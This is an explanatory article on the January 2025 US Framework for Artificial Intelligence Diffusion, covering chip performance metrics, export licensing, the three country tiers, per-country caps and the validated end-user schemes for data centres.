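# Tiered country access to AI chips and models under the 2025 US AI diffusion rule

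## AI chips, export licences and US control before 2025

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, was a January 2025 US export regulation. It sorted the world's countries into three groups and set different terms for each group to buy advanced AI chips and receive the unpublished weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of the most capable models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, published the rule in the last week of the Biden administration. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

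*BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, called the rule an unprecedented attempt to regulate how AI spreads around the world. But the diffusion rule reused the measurements, country lists and most of the legal mechanisms from licensing rules that BIS had been writing since 2022 to keep the same chips out of China.

### What the chips do and who makes them

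To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text or other data through it, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these operations at a time, very quickly, while an AI chip such as Nvidia's H100, a descendant of the graphics processor, does many thousands at once. One chip is still far too slow for a large model, so developers link tens of thousands of them in a cluster. How fast the chips exchange results then matters nearly as much as how fast each one calculates.

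Running a finished model, called inference, uses the same kind of arithmetic as training, with the weights held fixed. One answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but serving millions of users all day takes a great deal. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* that computing power is a bottleneck for every major AI company, both in building new systems and in deploying them widely. So a government that limits the chips going to a country limits what that country's firms can build and how much AI its data centres can serve. It does not necessarily limit what people there can use, since they can reach a model in a foreign data centre over the internet.

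Very few companies can supply these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and AMD is a distant second. Neither owns a factory for advanced chips, so both rely on TSMC in Taiwan, which also makes the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Each of these stages takes huge investment and decades of know-how, and Nvidia also benefits from the years AI developers have spent writing software for its products. American firms supply much of the other factory equipment and the software for chip design, which gives the US government influence over chip factories abroad.

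AI chips are concentrated in a small number of countries. Researchers working with Epoch AI, an AI research institute, gathered data on about 500 AI supercomputers up to March 2025. Machines in the United States provided about 75 per cent of the combined performance, those in China about 15 per cent, and those in all other countries about 10 per cent. These shares are rough because the data cover perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total and Chinese operators disclose little.

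To write limits into law, BIS needed one number for a chip's power. It uses total processing performance, or TPP. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), another law firm's note, reproduces the definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and the 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 494.5 trillion steps. That gives

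2 × 494.5 × 16 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes because the same chip works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Multiplying by the length cancels the difference, so the H100 scores about 15,800 either way. TPP also adds up across chips, so a thousand H100s come to about 15.8 million, and any mixture of hardware can be expressed as a number of "H100-equivalents". But TPP ignores how fast a chip reads its memory and how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

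### How an export licence works

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter starts by finding its product on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has a code, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Each entry gives the reasons for control, which the exporter looks up in a chart of countries, and lists exceptions that allow export without a licence. The entry for firearms, for example, exempts certain parts worth up to $500.

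Whether a product needs a licence also depends on its destination, and BIS sorts countries into lettered groups for this purpose. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain others that raise security or weapons concerns, and groups A:5 and A:6 contain partners.

Whether an export needs a licence also depends on the buyer. BIS publishes an Entity List of foreign companies and people who cannot receive controlled goods without a licence, wherever they are. For advanced chips, it also considers where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore counts as a Chinese buyer. This headquarters test is older than the diffusion rule and remained in use after it ended. In May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for such sales.

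If an export needs a licence, the exporter may still qualify for a licence exception, which lets it ship without applying if it meets stated conditions. Otherwise it applies, and BIS reviews the application under a policy set in advance for that kind of case. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant can persuade them otherwise. Case-by-case review falls between the two. The review policy can matter more than the licence requirement itself, and BIS can change one without the other. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement for certain chips bound for China and Macau but moved them from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

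Exporters do much of the policing. In its guidance on diversion, BIS lists warning signs that an exporter should investigate before going ahead with a sale, such as a data centre that cannot show it has the electricity and cooling to run the chips it has ordered. But an exporter's liability depends on what it knew. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report for members of Congress, notes that this standard limits firms' responsibility for how their exports are eventually used.

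### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

US export law covers an H100 shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre, even if the chip never enters the United States, because of a provision called the foreign direct product rule. The version for advanced chips, whose text appears in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), can bring a foreign-made chip under the EAR in two ways. Either the chip is itself the direct product of listed US technology or software, or the foreign plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is. One major American-designed machine on the production line can be enough to meet the second condition. The chip must also appear in one of the controlled entries and be going to a destination that the provision covers.

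The condition on a product's customer or destination has loosened over time. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS used a foreign direct product rule against a single customer in 2020, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, so anyone making chips for Huawei with US technology, software or equipment came under US law. In 2023 BIS expanded the advanced-chip version of the rule to cover several dozen destination countries, and the diffusion rule replaced that list with "any location worldwide".

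Lawyers at Gibson Dunn thought that BIS's use of these rules had arguably far outpaced its ability to enforce them outside the United States. BIS can still enforce them against some companies. In June 2026 it announced that the German manufacturer Bosch would pay $36 million for sending about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and car software to Huawei and its affiliates without a licence between 2020 and 2024. But a small reseller with no assets in the United States has much less to fear than Bosch, a multinational with a large American business to protect.

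### From China to some forty countries

On 7 October 2022 BIS imposed its first controls on AI chips as a class, along with controls on supercomputers and the machines that make advanced chips, all targeting China. BIS later wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it aimed to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance, including through AI models trained on such chips. It acted before consulting widely because, it explained, a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

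The 2022 rule covered chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to sell in China. These were versions of its A100 and H100 with the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. They were otherwise still powerful, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. According to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, BIS concluded that its original controls had left China with chips that could train models almost as well as the best available.

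The second round of controls, in October 2023, dropped link speed as a test. The Bureau of Industry and Security now looked at total processing performance (TPP) and at performance density, which relates a chip's processing performance to its size. This brought the A800 and H800 under control. Nvidia then produced the H20, which had fewer processing cores but fast memory. Because TPP doesn't measure memory speed, the H20 could score low and still be very useful for inference, or running trained models.

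The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to more countries, so that it covered destinations in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in the partner groups A:5 or A:6. A legal analysis on Mondaq put the number at 43 countries and described the purpose as cracking down on transshipment, the routing of goods through a third country to hide their final destination. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise attribute the controls on Central Asia and the Middle East partly to fear of diversion to China.

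BIS adopted a presumption of approval for licence applications to ship to countries outside D:5 and Macau, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in D:5 or Macau. Applications to ship to D:5 or Macau faced a presumption of denial, except for certain items that BIS reviewed case by case. A data centre in the Gulf owned by a local company could therefore expect approval, but it had to wait for the licence before receiving its chips. The 2023 rule did not limit how many chips it could buy.

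### What BIS set out to fix in January 2025

By the end of 2024 BIS had amended the chip controls several more times, and it still had two problems on its hands.

One problem was diversion. BIS wrote in the diffusion rule that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled places to buy chips they could not import directly. Others bought through unrelated middlemen. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes how a company such as Huawei could have a third firm buy the chips, or could rent time in an overseas data centre that had acquired them legitimately. Renting was harder to prevent because no hardware crosses a border. Adding countries to the list did not solve the problem either. The Carnegie analysts observe that smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after the 2023 controls, and they expected it to move again, perhaps to India or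 Latin America, if Washington controlled the next set of countries. A worldwide licence requirement was one way to avoid extending the controls each time smuggling moved.

The other problem was that large clusters were going up in countries that had agreed no security terms with the United States, and whoever controls a large enough cluster can train a frontier model on it. This would have been a problem even if no chip had ever reached China. Under the diffusion rule, models trained with 10^26 or more operations could be controlled. About 30,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed can perform that many operations in a hundred days. That is a big purchase, but a rich state or a large company could easily afford it.

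In October 2024, BIS introduced a scheme that let data centres apply for advance approval and then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. This gave operators who accepted scrutiny a faster way to get chips, but did little to control other operators, particularly in countries where no licence was required.

The preamble to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why the location of such clusters should concern the United States. It cites a US intelligence community assessment that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyber attacks and assist mass surveillance. It also says AI has great potential benefits for health care, education and food supply "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". BIS therefore offered access to advanced models and large clusters to countries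 and companies willing to accept certain safety and security measures, according to its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the statement that accompanied the rule.

In that statement Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, went further, saying the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". That aim needs different tools from stopping smugglers. Licences, audits and checks on buyers are a sensible way to prevent diversion, but preventing diversion doesn't justify rationing a buyer who diverts no chips. A cap on quantity makes sense only if the United States also cares how much computing power such a buyer accumulates.

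BIS wrote in the preamble that the rule would "address only the starkest risks" at the frontier of AI and leave the vast majority of the technology alone. In its comments of April 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, SIA (2025), called that claim incorrect because the rule put a worldwide licensing regime and country-by-country quotas on a vast array of mainstream computing products. The association had a good case on the breadth of the chip controls, since 3A090 covers a chip regardless of who buys it, and a hospital and a frontier laboratory can order the same H100. BIS could vary how many chips a buyer might have before licensing restrictions applied, and in which countries.

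## How the rule sorted countries into three groups

The October 2023 controls required licences for exports to a list of suspect destinations. Under the diffusion rule, BIS required a licence for every destination in the world, then listed the countries whose companies were exempt. An exporter that could previously send H100s to a Polish company without a licence now needed one because Poland was not on the list of exempt countries.

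Commentators called the listed partners Tier 1, the arms-embargoed countries and Macau Tier 3, and everyone else Tier 2.

### A licence for every destination

The requirement covered shipments from the United States, shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. It applied to the top class of AI chips, entry 3A090.a, and to computers containing them. A chip belongs to that class if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. For the weaker chips in 3A090.b, BIS kept the 2023 country list, so the new sorting did not affect them.

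BIS wrote that a worldwide licence requirement would let it examine any transaction with a higher risk of diversion and see where the chips were and who was using them. It thought some risk remained even when the chips went to a vetted buyer in an allied country with strong export controls. The requirement also gave BIS a legal basis for dealing with allies, because it can attach conditions to a licence exception only where a licence would otherwise be required.

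Some exceptions excluded only Tier 3 countries. One, which BIS extended from an earlier rule, let exporters send any other country chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres, such as graphics cards for gaming computers. Another covered private firms that develop, make or store AI chips. A packaging plant in Malaysia, for example, could handle H100s as long as it did not use them to train models and the finished goods went to customers outside Tier 3.

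### The eighteen partners

The most important list, in paragraph (a) of Supplement No. 5 to Part 740 of the EAR, named Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. It also included the United States, so American companies abroad counted as coming from a listed country.

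Companies based in these places could receive chips under a new licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, or AIA. Exporters didn't have to apply to use it, and there was no limit on quantity. The buyer had to sign a certificate once, and with each delivery the exporter had to tell the buyer in writing that it had shipped the goods under AIA. If the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the exporter also had to send the certificate to BIS.

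In the certificate, the buyer promised not to pass the chips to a prohibited user. It also promised that, without permission from BIS, it would not

- transfer the chips to any company located or headquartered outside the listed countries, or
- rent them to such a company for training a model above the rule's threshold for controlled weights.

Companies in partner countries could buy chips freely, but in return they had to promise to apply the US country list to their own customers, including those renting chips. For example, a German cloud provider could let a Polish firm run existing models or train smaller ones on its H100s, but it needed permission before the Polish firm used them to train a frontier model.

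The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet released with the rule, states: "No restrictions apply to chip sales to 18 key allies and partners." That is roughly right about quantity. BIS's description, "minimal changes", is more accurate, because exporters could already sell to most German or Japanese companies without a licence, and the rule added a certificate requirement.

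### The embargoed countries and the remainder

Tier 3 consisted of Country Group D:5 and Macau. BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for these destinations and for companies headquartered there but operating abroad.

The State Department, rather than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), determines which countries belong to D:5. According to a note to the country table, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes customs regulations, the group follows the department's list of arms embargoes. The list includes China and Russia but also Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the embargoes are a response to armed violence, not computing. It can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. BIS's *Conforming and Clarifying Changes to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2024) records that Cyprus, a member of the European Union, had left D:5 because the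 State Department suspended its embargo status from October 2023 to September 2024. If the department had let such a suspension lapse, the diffusion rule would have put Cyprus in the same group as China.

Tier 2 was every remaining country. BIS published no list of its members, which is one reason counts differ. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, puts the number of capped countries at approximately 120. But subtracting the United States, the 17 partners that are UN members (Taiwan is not) and roughly two dozen embargoed states from the UN's 193 members leaves about 150, so a count of 120 must omit some thirty sovereign states. The count can also exceed 150, because BIS sorts "destinations", some of which are not states. Aruba and Curaçao, for example, have their own entries in BIS's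 *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the table of country groups.

Buyers in Tier 2 countries could expect BIS to approve their licences until their country reached a cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents, after which BIS would refuse them. This was stricter for Poland, Switzerland and India, which had previously needed no licence. Exporters to Saudi Arabia and Vietnam had needed licences since 2023, and the rule added a cap but also an exception that let small orders through without a licence.

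### How the headquarters test worked

The AIA exception was available to companies located in a listed country unless the company or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the listed countries. This test applied to the company that owned the chips. BIS recognised that one firm may own a data centre's building, another its chips and a third may operate them, so a German tenant that owned the chips would not have been disqualified just because its landlord was Polish.

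The table shows how the test treated a large order of data-centre chips.

| Headquarters of the chips' owner | Data centre in | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Germany | No licence needed under AIA |
| Poland | Germany | Licence needed, presumption of approval, role of the cap unclear |
| Malaysia | Malaysia | Licence needed, presumption of approval up to the country cap |
| China | Malaysia | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
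| China | Germany | Licence needed, presumption of denial |

A company headquartered in Warsaw, for example, may want H100s for its own data centre near Frankfurt. The site is in a listed country but the owner isn't from one, so AIA is unavailable and the supplier must apply for a licence, attach a purchase order and wait. A German competitor can take delivery after signing a certificate.

It is hard to tell how BIS would then have handled the application, because two clauses of the review policy applied. One gave a presumption of approval to applications for exports to a listed country or to companies headquartered in one, and the Frankfurt site qualified by location. The next covered exports to an unlisted country or to companies headquartered in one, which included the Warsaw owner, and gave a presumption of approval only up to the country cap. It is also unclear whose cap would have applied,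 since BIS planned to count chips by destination and Germany had no cap. An American company building in Poland would have faced the same overlap in reverse. BIS would probably have resolved this in guidance had the rule survived. Until a cap filled up, both clauses led to approval, so the main effects on the Polish owner were delay and uncertainty.

A Chinese company's subsidiary that wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia faces the presumption of denial that BIS already applied to such buyers, whereas a Malaysian-owned company could expect a licence within the cap. The subsidiary also can't use the new exception for small orders, because its parent is Chinese.

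The headquarters test works well against companies buying chips through a subsidiary but does much less to stop them renting access to chips. If a Malaysian company owns the chips and leases time on them to a Chinese customer, the test applies to the Malaysian company because it is the buyer. To restrict the customer's access, BIS had to put conditions on the licence and check whether the Malaysian company followed them.

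### Why these eighteen

BIS gave two criteria for the partner list. The government had to have measures in place to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI for certain purposes. BIS described those purposes in two different ways. In the preamble's section on chips, they were to advance the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. In the section on model weights, they were activities with significant economic benefits. A country could easily meet one version and not the other. The White House used the security version, describing the 18 partners as places with "robust technology protection regimes" and technology ecosystems aligned with American interests, according to the lobbying firm ML Strategies.

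BIS did not publish a threshold for either criterion or an assessment of any country, so one can test the criteria only by comparing them with how the rule grouped countries.

The diversion criterion does not separate the countries well, at least on paper. Four international groups coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear supplies. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2024 table, Australia, Belgium, Austria, the Czech Republic, Greece and Hungary belong to all four, and also to A:5, the more trusted of the two partner groups. Yet the rule put only Australia and Belgium in Tier 1 and the other four countries in Tier 2. Switzerland and Poland also belong to all four international groups and were in Tier 2. Taiwan was in Tier 1, although it belongs to none of the four because of its diplomatic status.

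The European Union is an even harder case. Ten of its members were on the list and 17 were not, although all 27 apply the same EU regulation on exports of dual-use goods. National authorities enforce that regulation, and some do it better than others, so BIS may have had grounds for treating members differently. But goods move freely inside the EU, so a chip that reaches Germany can go on to Poland without an export declaration. The diffusion rule treated that shipment as a re-export that needed an American licence.

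The line between Tier 1 and Tier 2 didn't follow security alliances. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in Tier 2, including Poland, the Baltic states, Portugal and Türkiye, while militarily neutral Ireland was in Tier 1. Israel, a close US security partner, was in Tier 2 with Pakistan and Turkmenistan, as were Switzerland, Singapore and India.

Countries in the same group could be treated differently. According to the regulation's text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025), BIS could impose extra requirements on data-centre owners seeking advance approval in a Tier 2 country, depending on the risks of the location. So BIS could have been stricter with an applicant in Turkmenistan than with one in Switzerland, although both countries had the same default cap.

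The ecosystem criterion can explain some of the omissions, such as Latvia and Malta, which have small technology industries. It doesn't explain the omission of Israel, Singapore or Switzerland well, because their technology industries are strong, so BIS must have relied on either diversion or a judgement about shared interests. Diversion is plausible for Singapore, given the smuggling through Southeast Asia after 2023, and perhaps for India, where the Carnegie analysts thought smugglers might go next. I know of no comparable public case against Switzerland or Portugal.

 

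A country had to meet both criteria, and BIS never disclosed which one an excluded country had failed, so an official could explain almost any omission after the fact. The list appears to consist of the closest intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom), the places that matter most to the chip supply chain (Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan), and most of western and northern Europe. This grouping is a guess based on which countries made the list, and BIS did not describe the list in those terms.

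According to Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025), Biden administration officials defended the rule as a way to keep some chips and models from adversaries while making sales to friendly nations easier. Nvidia called it "sweeping overreach" and said it would stifle innovation. Nvidia objected to the rule's breadth, so its complaint would still apply if Poland and Portugal had been in the least restricted group.

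BIS offered a better defence in the preamble, arguing that the line between Tier 1 and Tier 2 mattered less than it seemed to. It expected Tier 2 countries to be able to develop any model short of the frontier within their caps, so a country left off the Tier 1 list lost the chance to build the very largest clusters on ordinary licences but kept most of its other access. If so, a short list was a cautious place to start, since adding a partner later is much easier than removing one. This is a reasonable argument for a short list, but it doesn't explain why Spain was on it and Portugal wasn't, and it depends on countries having some way to join.

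### Whether a country could move up

The rule had no procedure for a country to join the group of eighteen countries, which paragraph (a) only lists by name. BIS gave its criteria in the preamble but didn't explain how to apply or set a timetable or standard of proof. It committed to reviewing the chip allocations every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, but did not commit to reviewing the list.

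The closest a country could come to moving up a group was being listed in paragraph (b) of the same supplement, which was for countries whose governments had assured Washington that they would protect advanced chips. Paragraph (b) listed no countries when BIS published the rule. A listing could at most have doubled a country's cap, and its companies would still have had no access to AIA. The State and Commerce Departments could open talks on assurances themselves. Talks could also have begun with a company's licence application, because BIS asked applicants that wanted to exceed a cap to name the foreign officials it should contact.

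BIS could still have added a country to paragraph (a) at any time, because the law exempts export control rules from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments first. BIS was also used to revising its work quickly. The law firm DLA Piper notes in *Commerce Department unveils new rules on responsible diffusion of artificial intelligence technology* (2025) that two days after releasing the diffusion rule, BIS published another rule amending two of the new licence exceptions. BIS had promoted a country before, moving India into group A:5 in 2018 after India had joined three of the four export control groups and Washington had named it a major defence partner.

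A government hoping to follow India in 2025 had little guidance on how to do so. Austria and Greece belonged to the export control groups and Poland belonged to NATO, but none of them was placed in Tier 1. A Tier 2 government could spend years tightening its customs checks without knowing whether BIS would count them towards Tier 1 status. Companies had more guidance, because BIS published detailed guidelines for data-centre owners who wanted advance approval and hoped that the caps would push them to apply.

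## How many chips a Tier 2 country could get, and who would own them

A company that wanted H100s for a data centre in Malaysia, Poland or any other Tier 2 country could legally get them in four ways, and BIS set a separate limit for each.

| Channel | Who could own the chips | Limit | Roughly, in H100s | Counts towards the country's cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any company from outside Tier 3 | 26.9 million TPP per owner per year | 1,700 | No |
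| Ordinary licences | Any company from outside Tier 3 | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| National validated end user (NVEU) | A company that BIS had approved for that country | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
| Universal validated end user (UVEU) | An approved company headquartered in Tier 1 | 7% of the company's own computing power per Tier 2 country | Depends on the company | No |

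Only the limit on ordinary licences applied to a country as a whole. The other limits applied to each chip owner, so the number of chips a country could get depended on how many owners qualified and how large they were.

### Small orders

The Low Processing Performance licence exception, meant for small orders, let a company receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a licence. That is about $50 million worth of H100s at around $30,000 each. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of chip orders to fall below the limit, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

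The buyer had to certify that it had not used up its annual allowance, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. For a shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s), the exporter also had to notify BIS beforehand. According to the regulation's text in AGORA, the allowance belonged to the ultimate parent company, so a Malaysian group could not increase it by ordering through ten subsidiaries. The exception covered only direct exports to the owner, so a university that usually bought its computers from a local dealer would have had to find a foreign supplier willing to ship to it.

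BIS did not limit how many companies in one country could use the exception. Ten companies buying their full allowance would import 17,000 H100s a year, or 51,000 over three years. That is slightly more than the country's basic cap, and none of these chips would count towards it. But ten companies with 5,100 chips each are much less of a concern than one with 51,000, because it is hard to train a large model across separate data centres that belong to different companies. So the exception was fairly consistent with BIS's aim of controlling large clusters.

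It was less suited to stopping smugglers. A middleman with no Chinese parent could honestly certify that he had not used his allowance, receive 1,700 H100s and then resell them illegally. BIS would have known from the certificates where the chips first went, but someone would still have had to check in person that they were still there.

### The country allocation

A buyer without validated status needed an ordinary licence for anything larger than a small order. BIS counted chips licensed this way towards the country's allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027 combined. Once a country reached its limit, BIS would apply a "policy of denial", which leaves an applicant less room to argue than a presumption of denial.

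Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward a country's allocation. Switzerland's national supercomputer, Alps, has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, but it opened in 2024 and so would have used none of the Swiss allocation. Chips would also stop counting if they later broke or left the country. In the preamble, BIS wrote that it would total the TPP licensed "in a given calendar year", but the regulation has a cumulative total starting in 2025. Only the regulation has legal force, so the cumulative total would presumably have applied.

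An applicant had to attach a purchase order, and its licence would generally last one year instead of the usual four. These requirements made it harder for a company to reserve its country's allocation just to keep chips away from rivals, but a company with enough money could still have bought 50,000 H100s and left nothing for anyone else. The regulation gave the host government no role in dividing the allocation, so a ministry planning a national AI laboratory might have found that a private cloud company had applied first. The ministry could have tracked how much had been licensed through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a web page of guidance on the rule. The page had a dashboard, last updated on 10 February 2025, that showed how much TPP the agency had licensed to each country.

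If a country's government gave assurances to the United States, its allocation could rise by up to 100 per cent, to 1.58 billion TPP, which the law firm Perkins Coie estimated at roughly 100,000 high-end chips. It is less clear what the government had to promise. BIS mentioned only protecting advanced chips, while the White House described broader arrangements to align the country's export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States. The words "up to" suggest that a government offering less might have received a smaller increase, but BIS published no scale.

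Every Tier 2 country had the same basic allocation, whatever its size. India would have had one H100 for about every 29,000 people and Malta one for every 11. BIS wanted both to meet demand for AI services and to prevent large clusters, and one number could not do both well. An equal allocation makes sense for preventing large clusters, because training a given model takes the same number of chips in Malta as in India, but not for meeting demand, which depends on population and income.

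### Why the cap bought fewer of each newer chip

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a law firm's note, points out that the rule focused on total computing power because individual chips differ so much. The 50,000 figure is therefore correct only for H100s. Nvidia's next generation was already coming into use in early 2025. Each graphics chip in its GB200 system performs about 2,500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

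2,500 × 16 = 40,000 TPP per chip

790,000,000 ÷ 40,000 ≈ 19,750 chips

The same allocation thus covered fewer than 20,000 of the newer GB200 chips. The country would not have lost computing power by choosing them, since 20,000 GB200s can do about as much arithmetic as 50,000 H100s. They also use less electricity.

But the country would have fallen behind in relative terms, because its allocation stayed the same for three years. BIS observed that leading developers were increasing the scale of their training "by several multiples each year". If the largest clusters tripled in size annually, a country whose allocation equalled the largest cluster at the start of 2025 would have only a ninth of the largest cluster two years later. *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), a report by the research firm Rhodium Group, called the new conditions on Tier 2 the most consequential part of the framework and warned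 that the caps might become obsolete. The warning was a fair criticism of the country allocation, although BIS planned to set new figures for the years after 2027.

Buyers also had ways to get more out of an allocation. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, so a country near its cap would have done better to buy H200s for running large models. It could also have bought any number of H20s, which scored too low for BIS to count toward the cap. H20s are much less useful for training than for inference, so this gap was mostly harmless from BIS's point of view.

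### National validated end users

A data-centre owner could apply to become a national validated end user (NVEU) to get chips beyond the country allocation. It had to apply separately for each country. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that chips a company received under a licence before becoming an NVEU counted towards the host country's allocation. Once approved, the company no longer needed licences, and its chips counted towards its own allocation instead.

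An NVEU was allowed up to 40,000 installed H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2025. The limit rose by 20,000 a quarter to 120,000 in early 2026, then by 50,000 a quarter to 320,000 at the start of 2027, where it stayed for the year. It applied to everything the NVEU had installed under the rule, so one with 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could add only 20,000 in the following quarter. Every figure in BIS's table is an exact multiple of 15,825 TPP, so officials seem to have drawn up the schedule in H100s and then converted it.

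BIS said it based the schedule on the size of the clusters that developers use to train the largest models and on how fast those clusters would probably grow. It wanted to keep each NVEU about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster size that the most advanced models would need.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's objective as keeping Tier 2 countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule puts at 10^26 operations. The chip caps alone could not have done that. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, an NVEU's initial 40,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about 73 days, and 320,000 could do so in about nine. BIS relied instead on a separate ban on training such models in Tier 2 without permission. The cap was useful mainly if the ban failed, because if an owner ignored the ban or a government seized the data centre, the cluster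 would at least be smaller than those of leading American developers.

BIS did not limit the number of NVEUs in a country. Five of them could together have had 1.6 million H100-equivalents there in 2027, more than thirty times the basic country allocation. The rule therefore set no legal limit on the computing power a Tier 2 country could host, although it did limit how much companies could own there without American approval.

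It is hard to say how easily they would have got that approval, because the regulation set no deadline for deciding an NVEU application and was unclear about what the applicant's government had to do. Under one passage, the US government "may" seek assurances from the host government before granting NVEU status. But the guidelines for approved data centres made Tier 2 companies eligible "if there is a government-to-government arrangement", which makes the arrangement sound compulsory. On that reading, even an Indian company with a perfectly secure data centre could not have been approved until India and the US had reached an arrangement.

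### Universal validated end users

A company headquartered in Tier 1, which included the United States, could apply to become a universal validated end user, or UVEU. That one approval would let it build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3. BIS said it would decide complete applications within 30 days "as appropriate" and committed not to add conditions beyond its published guidelines.

A UVEU had no fixed allocation. Its limits were shares of all the AI computing power that it and its parents and subsidiaries owned:

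- It could put no more than 25 per cent outside Tier 1.
- It could put no more than 7 per cent in any one Tier 2 country.
- If it was headquartered in the United States, it could put no more than 50 per cent abroad.

An American cloud company with one million H100-equivalents must keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It can put up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it needs at least four countries to use the full amount. The 70,000 chips it can put in Malaysia exceed the country's basic allocation of 50,000 and do not count against it.

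These limits made a company's growth in Tier 2 depend on its growth elsewhere. A company at the 25 per cent limit had to install three chips in Tier 1 for each additional one in Tier 2. A company at the 7 per cent limit in Malaysia needed about thirteen more chips outside Malaysia for each additional one there. With these limits, BIS tried to let American companies sell computing power around the world while keeping most of it at home. Rhodium Group objected that the ratios defied market logic in some cases. A company chooses a site for its electricity, land and customers, but under the ratios it could have to turn down a good site in Malaysia because it had not yet finished building in Ohio.

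The White House said that the 7 per cent share would probably amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips". A company would have needed almost 2.9 million H100-equivalents in total to put even 200,000 in one country. The claim is more plausible for all Tier 2 countries together, since a company with one million could place 250,000 across them.

Percentage limits also favour companies that are already large. A newer American cloud company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could have put only 7,000 in Malaysia as a UVEU. As an NVEU, it would have had a fixed limit of 320,000 by 2027 instead of a percentage, but it is unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have let it choose. BIS said that companies headquartered anywhere outside Tier 3 could apply for NVEU status "with certain limitations". Morrison Foerster read the rule as offering that status to companies that were not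 eligible to be UVEUs, which would have left this company with the 7,000 limit.

### What an approved data centre had to do

BIS published one set of guidelines for both kinds of validated end user. The guidelines covered the company that owned the chips and the building that housed them. If a different company operated the chips, it needed its own approval.

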